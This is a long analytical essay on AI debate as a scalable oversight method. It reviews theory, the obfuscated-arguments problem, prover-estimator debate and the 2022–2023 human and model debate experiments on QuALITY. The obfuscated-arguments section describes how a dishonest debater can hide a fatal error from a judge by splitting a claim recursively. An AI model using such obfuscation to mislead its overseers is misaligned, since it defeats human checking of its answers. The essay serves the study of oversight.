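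If the answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, the honest debater wins, since they can reveal them all without the opponent's help. With one more relevant fact, debate can fail completely. Suppose a four-round debate is about whether all five doors of a building are locked. The honest debater shows the judge four locked doors, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge never sees the fifth door and, because locked doors are rare, concludes that it is probably unlocked.

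A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to use a turn to give the solution, as Bob did when he brought up expedited passport service. If the debate ends before that turn, the judge picks the wrong answer.

Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Both sides present their strongest points early, so the judge can get close to the truth long before hearing everything. Kovařík and Carey also derived that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if its result depends heavily on who speaks last.

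In their model, accuracy could stay flat for several rounds and then jump when the last necessary fact comes out, which is a more specific prediction about extra rounds than the complexity analogy gives. But the model covers only the selective use of true facts, so it applies better to debates about stories hidden from the judge, where a program verifies the quotes, than to debates about physics.

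### Obfuscated arguments

A more serious difficulty came out of the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither debater is able to locate. (This is the OpenAI researcher Elizabeth Barnes, not the philosopher who wrote about predictivism.)

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a huge number from a public factoring challenge. An honest debater can use a quick test to show that it has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which claim was false could factor the number, which nobody knows a fast way to do. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge in practice,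 because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different.

Their general recipe is harder to detect. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater chooses a statement *A* that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*." Exactly one of these is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. Every step doubles the number of assertions, but only one is false. After ten steps there are 1,024, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

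When an honest debater can't find the flaw in a long, incorrect argument, they can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart. Other researchers had raised this theoretical possibility years before Barnes and Christiano found that people could make such flawed arguments in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question they were studying.

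The 2018 theory avoids the problem of hidden false steps only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find them. For debaters with limits, Barnes and Christiano narrowed the class of questions they hoped debate could settle from PSPACE to MA, which roughly covers questions whose answers a debater could justify to the judge entirely in writing. Often that isn't feasible, because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument can be short in terms that an AI system understands but far too long to produce in steps that a person can check.

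Barnes and Christiano gave a reason to expect debate to fail on problems that need long chains of reasoning, against dishonest debaters who know how to obfuscate. Michael and colleagues later reported that obfuscation was not a significant problem in their debates about stories, where an honest debater can usually point to the text.

### A reply to obfuscation

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw.

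1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or accepts it as about right. She then breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the main claim, which may differ from the one he gave before. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other.
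5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is mistaken, and they repeat the process with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice would probably have won under the old rules, but now she can't expect to gain from any of the subclaims, because Bob's estimates are right on average.

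However, Bob can also attack a correct argument by expressing slight doubt about every step, so an honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε, where ρ is small.

For example, suppose that eight of twelve studies support a drug, and Alice claims that most of them do. Her claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong, so ρ is 8 ÷ 2 = 4. If her claim instead depends on all twelve steps of a proof, one wrong step is enough to defeat it, so ρ is 12 ÷ 1 = 12. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 for the drug and 1,728 for the proof. For the proof, this is no better than checking steps at random.

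Alice must also know the answers to all her subclaims. If either assumption fails, the protocol may reject a true answer, but the guarantee against a dishonest Alice still holds. Under that guarantee, Bob has a good strategy that needs only moderately more computation than Alice's, as long as there are few subclaims at each step. The guarantee doesn't cover whether training will find that strategy. In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem, which had been wrong because of how they defined stability.

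This is a respectable repair by Lakatos's standard because it leads to new predictions. Debaters with unequal roles who state probabilities should resist obfuscation better than two debaters who make speeches. The change would count as empirically progressive only if experiments confirmed this. It also can't be used to explain away an early failure, since an experiment that used the old rules doesn't test the new ones.

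### The predictions by date

| Year | Source | Prediction or condition | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | It is harder to lie than to refute a lie | Central claim, left to experiment in each setting |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | At equilibrium, both debaters are honest | Hoped |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Training can find this equilibrium without making agents less capable | Hoped |
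| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | More statements let the same judge settle harder questions | Proved for ideal players, an analogy for people |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Judges' opinions settle by the end | Required, and measurable |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Debate needs matched debaters and evidence that nobody can fake | Asserted as conditions |
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Judges may cling to false beliefs | Worry, left to experiment |
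| 2019 | *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* | Debate helps judges above a threshold of ability and harms those below it | Intuition |
| 2019 | Kovařík and Carey | Truth wins if there is time for every relevant fact, and can lose otherwise | Proved in a simple model |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Dishonest debaters can win with long arguments whose flaw nobody can find | Observed in human debates |

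None of these gives the size of an expected gain, though the 90% target comes closest. They also don't include a forecast that debate will beat consultancy. They don't state that judges should become more accurate as both debaters become more skilled, but a reader in 2018 could have derived it. If honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, an honest debater should have a clearer advantage as play gets closer to equilibrium.

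### The core and its supporting assumptions

In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the programme is the central claim. To get from there to a result in an experiment, one needs at least these auxiliary hypotheses:

- The debaters are about equally strong and play close to their best.
- The judge can follow the arguments, check some of the facts and give up a mistaken belief.
- The debate is long enough for the relevant points to come out.
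- An honest debater can locate the flaw in a false argument.

Barnes and Christiano's finding threatens the last of these, and prover-estimator debate tries to do without it.

The comparison with Lakatos is imperfect because the scientists he described had decided not to give up their core claims. Irving and colleagues treated their central claim as something to test separately in each setting, so debate could work for stories and fail for physics without contradicting them. This is candid, but it makes the general idea easy to protect, since any failure can be treated as evidence about that setting only.

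Barnes and colleagues were prepared, though, to count it as a negative result if they found a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won. Irving and Askell thought a negative result might be more trustworthy than a positive one, because they expected supervision to get harder as AI systems improved.

### What rival explanations would expect

If a debate experiment with language models succeeds, at least three explanations other than the central claim are plausible.

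One possible explanation for why debate helps judges is retrieval. Debaters can read a story that the judge can't, so they find the relevant passages and the judge works out the answer from those. The arguments around the quotes may contribute nothing, and a good search tool might do just as well.

The honest side might also win because the models lie badly. Developers train commercial models to be truthful and helpful, so a model told to defend a wrong answer may argue weakly or concede. Irving and Askell had the same worry about human debaters, who may lack the practice or inclination to lie well. If the honest side's advantage came from this training, it could disappear in models trained to win.

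Any two-sided presentation may also help, because someone who hears a case for each answer is less likely to overlook an alternative, even if the two speakers never respond to each other. The central claim is about refutation, so it implies that the replies matter.

| Experiment | Central claim | Retrieval | Models lie badly | Two sides help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the text from the judge | Debate helps | Debate helps | Debate helps | Debate helps |
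| Show the judge everything, but use more capable debaters | Debate helps | Little or no effect | Debate helps | Debate helps somewhat |
| Train debaters to win on either side | Benefit persists or grows | Little change once they quote well | Benefit shrinks | Little change |
| Remove the replies and keep the opening statements | Benefit shrinks | Little change if the same quotes appear | Little change | Little change |

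Comparing debate with consultancy does less to separate these explanations. An adviser who has to defend a wrong answer will leave out the most useful passages and present only one side, so debate should do better under either the retrieval or the two-sided account. If models are bad at lying, judges should also see through many dishonest advisers, and the gap between debate and consultancy could be small.

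## Why did the first debates with human judges fail to help?

In 2022 a group based mainly at New York University ran the first two debate experiments on *QuALITY* and found no benefit in either. Freelance writers argued for the answers and other people judged them, without any language model, much as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had recommended three years earlier.

### One argument for each answer

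Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published the first experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, in April 2022. They hired 14 writers. A writer read a story, received a question with two possible answers, argued for one of them in at most 500 characters, and picked one to three snippets from the story as evidence. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, so they had good reason to make the arguments for wrong answers convincing. They produced 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers. The arguments for the two answers were independent, so neither responded to the other.

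The judges were 194 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a timer. They then had 90 seconds with the full story and any help included in their condition, followed by 30 seconds to settle on an answer. In one condition they got only the story, in another they also got both sides' snippets, and in a third they got the story, the snippets and the arguments.

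The researchers picked the wrong answer for each question because it had fooled most readers in a hurry, because most careful readers had named it the best distractor, or for both reasons. They reported accuracy separately for these groups:

| Why they picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
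| Careful readers named it | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points. Accuracy was about 2 to 5 points lower with both snippets and arguments than with snippets alone, but Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

Many judges didn't trust the arguments. Of 91 who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the failure. In a pilot, changing the limit from 60 to 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference, and in the main experiment the median judge who saw arguments finished in 57 seconds.

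Some judges also seem to have relied on superficial features such as length. Every ten extra words in an argument raised its answer's share of the votes by 1.2 percentage points. But length didn't indicate which answer was right, since arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

In the middle condition, judges saw only the snippets that advocates for each side had chosen. This was already a contest of evidence, like the 2018 game in which two players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit without using words. If that counts as debate, a simple form of debate did help in April 2022, and the written arguments added nothing. Snippets chosen by a neutral reader might have helped just as much, but the study didn't test them.

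The experiment was also a poor test of the central claim, because nobody had a chance to refute a lie. Parrish and colleagues made this point themselves, suggesting that debate might need several turns in which each side could point out flaws in the other's argument. They left the question to future research.

### Adding a rebuttal

The same group tested the suggestion within six months in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They reused the stories, questions and arguments from the first experiment and hired new writers to attack the arguments, so each answer now had an argument in its favor and a counterargument against its rival.

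The researchers chose the judges more carefully this time. They hired 32 of 144 applicants for a pilot, then kept the 16 who did best when they could see the story, which may have favored people who had little need for the arguments. In the main experiment, judges could see the story and had up to five minutes for each verdict. They gave one verdict after reading the opening arguments and another after the counterarguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with the snippets but no arguments.

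Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant "abstain." At first, the bonuses made it worth abstaining unless a judge was at least 60% sure. When judges were more confident than expected, the researchers changed the bonuses to raise this threshold to 75%. The table shows the second verdicts, and its last column leaves out abstentions.

| Threshold and condition | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
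|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, snippets only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60%, with arguments and counterarguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75%, snippets only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75%, with arguments and counterarguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The counterarguments changed accuracy very little. With the lower threshold, judges who read arguments were correct 72.8% of the time before the counterarguments and 72.2% after. With the higher threshold, accuracy with arguments rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but accuracy without arguments rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%. When the researchers left out abstentions, they found no significant effect of arguments, counterarguments or bonuses on accuracy. With only 16 judges, they could have missed a small benefit, though there is no sign of one in the figures. With the lower threshold, judges who read arguments were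 also more often confidently wrong.

Parrish and colleagues checked whether bad writing could explain the failure by rating the arguments for four stories. The average rating was above 7 out of 10 for every type of argument, and 85% to 90% of the counterarguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But a high rating meant only that the raters couldn't think of a much better argument, and an experienced debater might have. The raters also noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to debate. The honest side has less of an advantage on such questions because its opponent doesn't need to say anything false.

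In Lakatos's terms, the researchers' explanation of their first failure was respectable because it led to a new prediction, that judges would benefit from hearing the other side's objections. That prediction failed, which makes the explanation ad hoc in his second sense. Almost anyone would have expected the prediction to hold, so its failure is more informative than its success would have been. Supporters could still reply that one rebuttal was too few.

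Another possible explanation is that the crowdworkers who judged the first experiment fell below the threshold of ability that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had suggested. The second experiment used a more select group of judges and still found no gain. But nobody had said where the threshold was, so one could explain any failure by assuming a higher threshold. This explanation can't be tested until someone measures judges' ability separately and predicts which of them will benefit.

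### Three explanations after a success

In 2023 Michael and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the two-turn study, reported that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They listed three differences that might explain why their experiment had succeeded:

- **Length.** The judge could always ask for another round, so debaters had to expect an answer to anything they said. In 2022 the exchange ended after one rebuttal at most.
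- **Questions.** The judge could question the debaters and ask them to clarify.
- **A hidden story.** The judge saw only the passages that debaters quoted. The 2022 judges could skim the story, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments.

Michael and colleagues offered these three explanations as suspicions, and their experiment couldn't separate them because it changed all three factors at once. They wrote that the 2022 judges had 90 seconds with the story, but judges in the second 2022 experiment had five minutes. If anything, this strengthens the third explanation, because those judges needed the debaters even less.

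The experiments differed in two other ways that the list omits. Twelve of the 19 people who debated and judged in 2023 belonged to a university debate team, whereas the 2022 writers were freelancers. The 2022 experiments also used a different baseline. They compared snippets plus arguments with snippets alone, while the 2023 experiment compared two debaters with one adviser. Both results could hold for the same debates if the second debater helps mainly by supplying quotes that a lone adviser would leave out.

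Later researchers tested some of these features through ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a design to see whether it matters.

### Did the judge's questions matter?

Khan and colleagues ran two versions of debates between language models. In one, human judges read a finished transcript. In the other, they could comment after each round, ask for clarification and direct questions to either debater. Judges were equally accurate in both versions, which surprised the researchers because questions should let judges steer a debate toward whatever they are most unsure about.

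When models acted as judges, questions did harm. On a set of 400 questions, interactive debate was less accurate than ordinary debate for every judge model that Khan and colleagues tried. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary tests with a much newer model, and left questions out of their main experiments. (The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues also left them out, but only because of Khan and colleagues' result, so they don't count as further evidence.)

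One possible reason is that a debater, unlike a lone adviser, already has an opponent to ask the awkward questions. Khan and colleagues did find that model judges became more accurate over successive rounds of consultancy, and suspected that repeated questioning made the judges less willing to go along with the adviser.

These results come from debates between models, which may respond badly to questions. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, debate in place of people, judges often complained that they couldn't get it to produce new quotes. Questions might therefore help more when the debaters are human, but no experiment has shown this. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that a lack of questions caused the failures of 2022.

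### Did length matter?

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from one to six. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, got significantly worse after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments, because debaters need a second round to criticize each other and a third to defend themselves.

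They attributed the lack of improvement to the dishonest debater becoming more persuasive as the debate goes on, partly because the honest one chooses quotes badly. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated single arguments in the same work, each next to a fixed, empty reply from the opponent, arguments for the wrong answer became less convincing in later rounds and those for the right answer became more convincing. The cause of the lack of improvement is therefore uncertain.

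Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge could see the whole problem. Cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect on accuracy, which they called "a mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method. They also found no significant difference between debates in which both sides write at once and debates in which the second speaker can answer the first within the same turn.

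In 2026 Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from debates about programming and visual puzzles. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

This last result doesn't show that refutation is useless, because removing the rebuttals didn't remove all refutation. In Elasky and colleagues' format, one model proposes a solution and a second model reads it before writing its opening statement, so that statement is already a reply. The one-turn debates that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues ran are a stricter test of whether refutation helps, because both debaters write without seeing each other's argument. They can only anticipate objections, based on which answer the other side must defend.

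These one-turn results count against the central claim, at least for models not trained to debate. Judges did no worse when the debaters could not reply to each other, as one would expect if debate helps through retrieval or simply by presenting two sides. Kenton and colleagues noted that models trained to debate might make better use of later rounds. Supporters can also say that the questions were too easy to need a long exchange, but they would then have to name questions that do need one.

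However, the ablations don't fully test the explanation Michael and colleagues gave, that debaters are more careful about what they say when another round may follow. A model that follows written instructions and earns nothing for winning has no such reason to be careful. The two 2022 experiments didn't test this explanation either. The two-turn study reused opening arguments from the first experiment, whose writers had expected no reply, and nobody could answer the counterarguments. A proper test would need human debaters or trained models, some of whom know that the debate will end after one turn and others that it may continue.

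### Did hiding the story matter?

The third explanation has the most support. Before settling on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. When GPT-4 debated and Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic, judged, the debates didn't improve the judge's answers. The researchers thought the weaker model's poor judgment was the main obstacle, but they also pointed out that a judge with the same information as the debaters can rely on its own knowledge and disregard the debate. Some of the 2022 crowdworkers similarly ignored the arguments and searched the story themselves.

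In a different ablation, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge three versions of a debate about a story it couldn't see: quotes with arguments, arguments without quotes, and quotes without arguments. It was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered its accuracy because the arguments gave the dishonest debater more ways to persuade. The researchers kept arguments in their other experiments because people find them more natural to read.

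In 2022, human judges with access to the story had also scored highest with snippets alone and somewhat lower when they could read arguments too. A model judge that couldn't see the story produced the same order, which suggests that tired crowdworkers or short deadlines did not cause the 2022 result. This finding also limits what we can conclude from the third explanation. Hiding the story makes quotes far more valuable, since the judge has no other access to the text, and this alone may turn a failed experiment into a successful one without making the arguments any more useful. Human judges seem to have relied on quotes as well. Of the 16 who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' preparatory experiments, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotes.

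Elasky and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from debate's weaker results when judges can see the passage, including the 2022 results. They suggest that some of debate's success with hidden passages comes from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better.

### An old plan or an easier test?

Hiding the story from judges followed the plan that Irving and colleagues had made in 2018, and was not a retreat to an easier test. They wanted to imitate a gap in ability, but they also had a practical reason. Some questions come with more material than any person could take in, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the whole internet, so debaters would have to show the judge small parts of it. The 2022 experiments departed from this plan by letting judges search the text themselves.

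Michael and colleagues argued that a hidden text is also a better model of supervising a system that knows far more than its judge. Kenton and colleagues, who also wanted to test gaps in reasoning ability, called hiding the text artificial. These views are compatible, because a hidden text is a fair model of a supervisor who lacks information but a poor model of one who has the information and can't follow the reasoning.

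The design was therefore legitimate, but it made success a less risky prediction, because retrieval alone could produce it. When judges can search the story themselves, retrieval helps them less, so success depends more on the arguments. Michael and colleagues began their pilots in the fall of 2022, when the first null result was months old, so they were correcting a design that had failed. Their success supports the corrected design, but it doesn't show that the programme had expected the earlier failures.

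The 2022 setting also resembles the common situation where a supervisor can open a long document but has no time to read it all. The later ablations don't cover this case. They used model debaters and mostly model judges, and none gave human judges limited time with the full text while changing one feature of the original experiment.

The pilot for the two-turn study came close to making the missing comparison. Its 32 judges gave two verdicts before they could see the story, some with snippets and arguments and others with snippets alone. Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to select judges and set a time limit. A full experiment would hide the story from half of the judges and, within each half, show some judges the snippets and arguments and others only the snippets. If arguments helped only the judges who couldn't see the story, the third explanation would be right about the arguments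 themselves. If arguments helped neither group, any benefit in either group would come from the snippets.

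## Did debates between skilled humans help judges?

In November 2023, Michael and colleagues published the New York University group's next experiment, in which people debated stories hidden from the judge. Judges chose the right answer after 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant.

### How a session worked

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They debated questions about science fiction stories from the HARD subset of *QuALITY*. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. The researchers kept only questions that careful readers said took more than a sentence or two of the story to answer, so a single quote would seldom settle a debate.

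The judge began by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. In later rounds the judge commented first and the debaters replied one after the other. The judge saw both speeches at the same time, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs and the delay would have given them away. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of verified quotes, so one round could reveal no more than about 1.8% of the story. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per speech, which made the limits per round the same as in a debate.

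After each round the judge revised the probabilities and either stopped or asked for another round. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, but the judges were always human.

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

The researchers paid judges by the hour, whatever their verdicts, and ranked them on a leaderboard by their average score. The score for one session was

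log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is certain of the right answer scores 0, one who gives it 50% scores −1, and one who gives it 1% scores −6.6.

Suppose a judge privately thinks that answer A has an 80% chance of being right. Reporting 80% earns −0.32 if A is right and −2.32 if B is right, so the judge can expect 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) = −0.72. Any other report does worse:

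| Reported probability for A | Score if A is right | Score if B is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

The same is true of any belief *q*, because a judge who reports *r* has an expected score of *q* log₂ *r* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *r*), which is highest when *r* equals *q*. The penalty for each further round doesn't change this, because it doesn't depend on the final report. For a judge who is 90% sure, the expected gain from another round outweighs the penalty if the round is likely to raise that confidence by about two percentage points. Without a penalty, the judge could keep asking until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

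Each debater scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. Both debaters would do better to leave the judge at 50% than to gamble on an even chance of 99% or 1%, so this game, unlike the 2018 one, isn't strictly zero-sum.

### How large was the difference?

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Quoted characters per round | Average judge score | Calibration error |
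|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Michael and colleagues compared the two human conditions with a standard test for two proportions. Judges were right in about 130 of the 154 debates and 71 of the 96 consultancies, which makes 201 of 250 sessions, or 80.4%. If the two protocols were equally good, the difference between their percentages would have a standard error of

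√(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) ≈ 0.052,

or 5.2 points. The actual difference was 10.5 points, about twice the standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.04).

This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level. If judges had been right in one more consultancy, *p* would have been about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 21 points, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

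The test also assumes that the sessions were independent, but the same people judged many of them, and the researchers often used several questions from one story. When Michael and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between judges, *p* rose to 0.049. Later evidence makes it less likely that the result was a fluke. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were 88% accurate in debates between AIs and 78% accurate in consultancy with an AI. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but consultancy didn't.

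Judges' accuracy in human debates was close to the highest possible. Some of the official answers were disputable or wrong, and the researchers estimated that even someone who knew the story would agree with only about 92.5% of them. The two best judges judged a combined 36 human debates and were right in all of them.

### One spy story under four conditions

Michael and colleagues published transcripts for one question under all four conditions. They picked it to illustrate their findings, so it isn't further evidence, but it makes the differences between the conditions easier to understand. In *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

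In the human debate, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance after the opening statements. The honest debater later quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

In the human consultancy, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer and kept quoting Pashkov's remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The consultant even quoted the line in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never the one in which he plants it. The judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, then for the beginning and the end of the story. After 11 speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence but suspected that "evidence could be being hidden here."

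The two GPT-4 debaters repeated the same few quotes, and the dishonest one cited the planted invoice as support for its own answer. The judge called the exchange "circular" and stopped at 65% confidence in the right answer. The GPT-4 consultant assigned to defend the correct answer brought the judge to 99% confidence in three speeches.

### Shorter debates and better-calibrated judges

Human debates were 68% as long as human consultancies and contained 61% as much quoted text. On average, debaters revealed 3.5% of the story and consultants 5.8%. Judges did better with debate even though they saw less of the story, which counts against the simplest retrieval explanation, that debate helps because judges see more quotes. But two debaters may choose more useful quotes than one consultant, as they did in the spy story.

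Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it but didn't, so a debater needs fewer quotes to support a claim than a consultant, who has no opponent.

Only the judges of human debates averaged better than −1, the score a judge would get by answering 50% and stopping at once. In human consultancy, judges picked the right answer in 74% of sessions but averaged −1.24, because some of their wrong verdicts were very confident. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 points of that average, so even without it judges would have done no better than by answering 50% every time.

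A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right in about 70% of the cases where they say 70%. To calculate the calibration error in the table, the researchers grouped final verdicts into bands of 10 percentage points and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Judges of human debates had the smallest error, but when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies.

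### Why judges made mistakes

The researchers read all 24 human debates and 25 human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled each with one or more causes.

In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so judges were only slightly better than chance at catching them. If half of the consultants were dishonest, judges must have believed honest ones about 88% of the time to reach 74% accuracy.

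Debates failed for more varied reasons. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the final verdict. In 21%, one debater failed to respond to the other.

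Michael and colleagues concluded that better training could prevent many of these errors. For example, judges could be required to wait one more round after changing their minds. Bowman, a coauthor of the study, was less hopeful in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides about the same work. He thought there might be few easy gains left on *QuALITY* after such an intensive effort.

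The error analysis is biased because it covers only debates that the honest side lost, where mistakes by honest debaters are bound to be common. Nobody made a similar count of mistakes by dishonest debaters in the roughly 130 debates they lost, and more skilled dishonest debaters might have won some of those.

### Had anyone predicted these results?

That judges would do better than chance after reading quotes from a hidden story was a safe prediction. The advantage of debate over consultancy is more interesting, but nobody had published a forecast of it. The researchers collected data from February to August 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes the study as the first to use this baseline. The group very likely expected debate to win, since it designed consultancy as a worst case, and it chose the baseline before it had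 any consultancy results to fit. That makes the result more than an accommodation. Even so, it was not a risky prediction, because the retrieval and two-sided explanations lead to it too. (Whether consultancy is a fair baseline is a separate question.)

The late start also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The mix of participants changed over the months, and by June they had plenty of practice judging human debates but were new to consultancy. The statistical model accounted for differences between judges, but not for differences between debaters or the effects of practice. More practice with debate would exaggerate debate's advantage, while the general experience judges had gained by June would reduce it.

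GPT-4 joined in July, and debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. Michael and colleagues afterwards attributed this to GPT-4's weak arguments, and they had good evidence that the arguments were weak. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much text per round as human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower for responding to its opponent.

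GPT-4 was especially bad at deceiving judges, who chose correctly in 87% of sessions with dishonest GPT-4 consultants but only 74% with honest ones. Participants advised one another to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the story, because a model defending a wrong answer might reveal the right one. The researchers acknowledged that GPT-4 may have deceived judges poorly because it was trained to be honest and helpful.

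The explanation is not ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense, because it implies that debate should outperform consultancy once models can lie well. But it can also be used too freely. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two later pilots by the same group, in which people who couldn't program judged questions about code. Each pilot had ten sessions per protocol. Judges were right in 80% of debates in both pilots, and in 100% of consultancies in the first and 90% in the second. The postmortem attributes these results to models that argued too weakly for wrong answers. It argues that the results are not "a negative result for debate" because high accuracy in consultancy shows that the test wasn't valid.

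The pilots had too few sessions to prove much either way. Researchers who discard experiments in which accuracy in consultancy is high risk biasing the comparison, because debate is compared with consultancy and will tend to win in the experiments they keep. They could avoid this by checking separately whether the models can lie well, for example by having other people rate their arguments for wrong answers.

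### A forecast about skill

Michael and colleagues treated GPT-4 as an unskilled debater and their human participants as skilled ones. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. They took this as evidence that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, a trend that should continue in stronger AI systems. They thought their error analysis supported this, since skilled honest debaters would miss less evidence and skilled dishonest consultants would hide more of it.

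The data behind this forecast were thin. By the same test as before, the 6-point rise in debate has a *p* of about 0.22 and the 6-point fall in consultancy a *p* of about 0.33. Debate's advantage was significant with people and absent with GPT-4, but this does not show that skill was the cause. Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, warned against this common inference, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. Here the advantage was 10.5 points with people and −2.1 with GPT-4, a difference of 12.6 points with a standard error of about 8.3, which gives a *p* of about 0.13.

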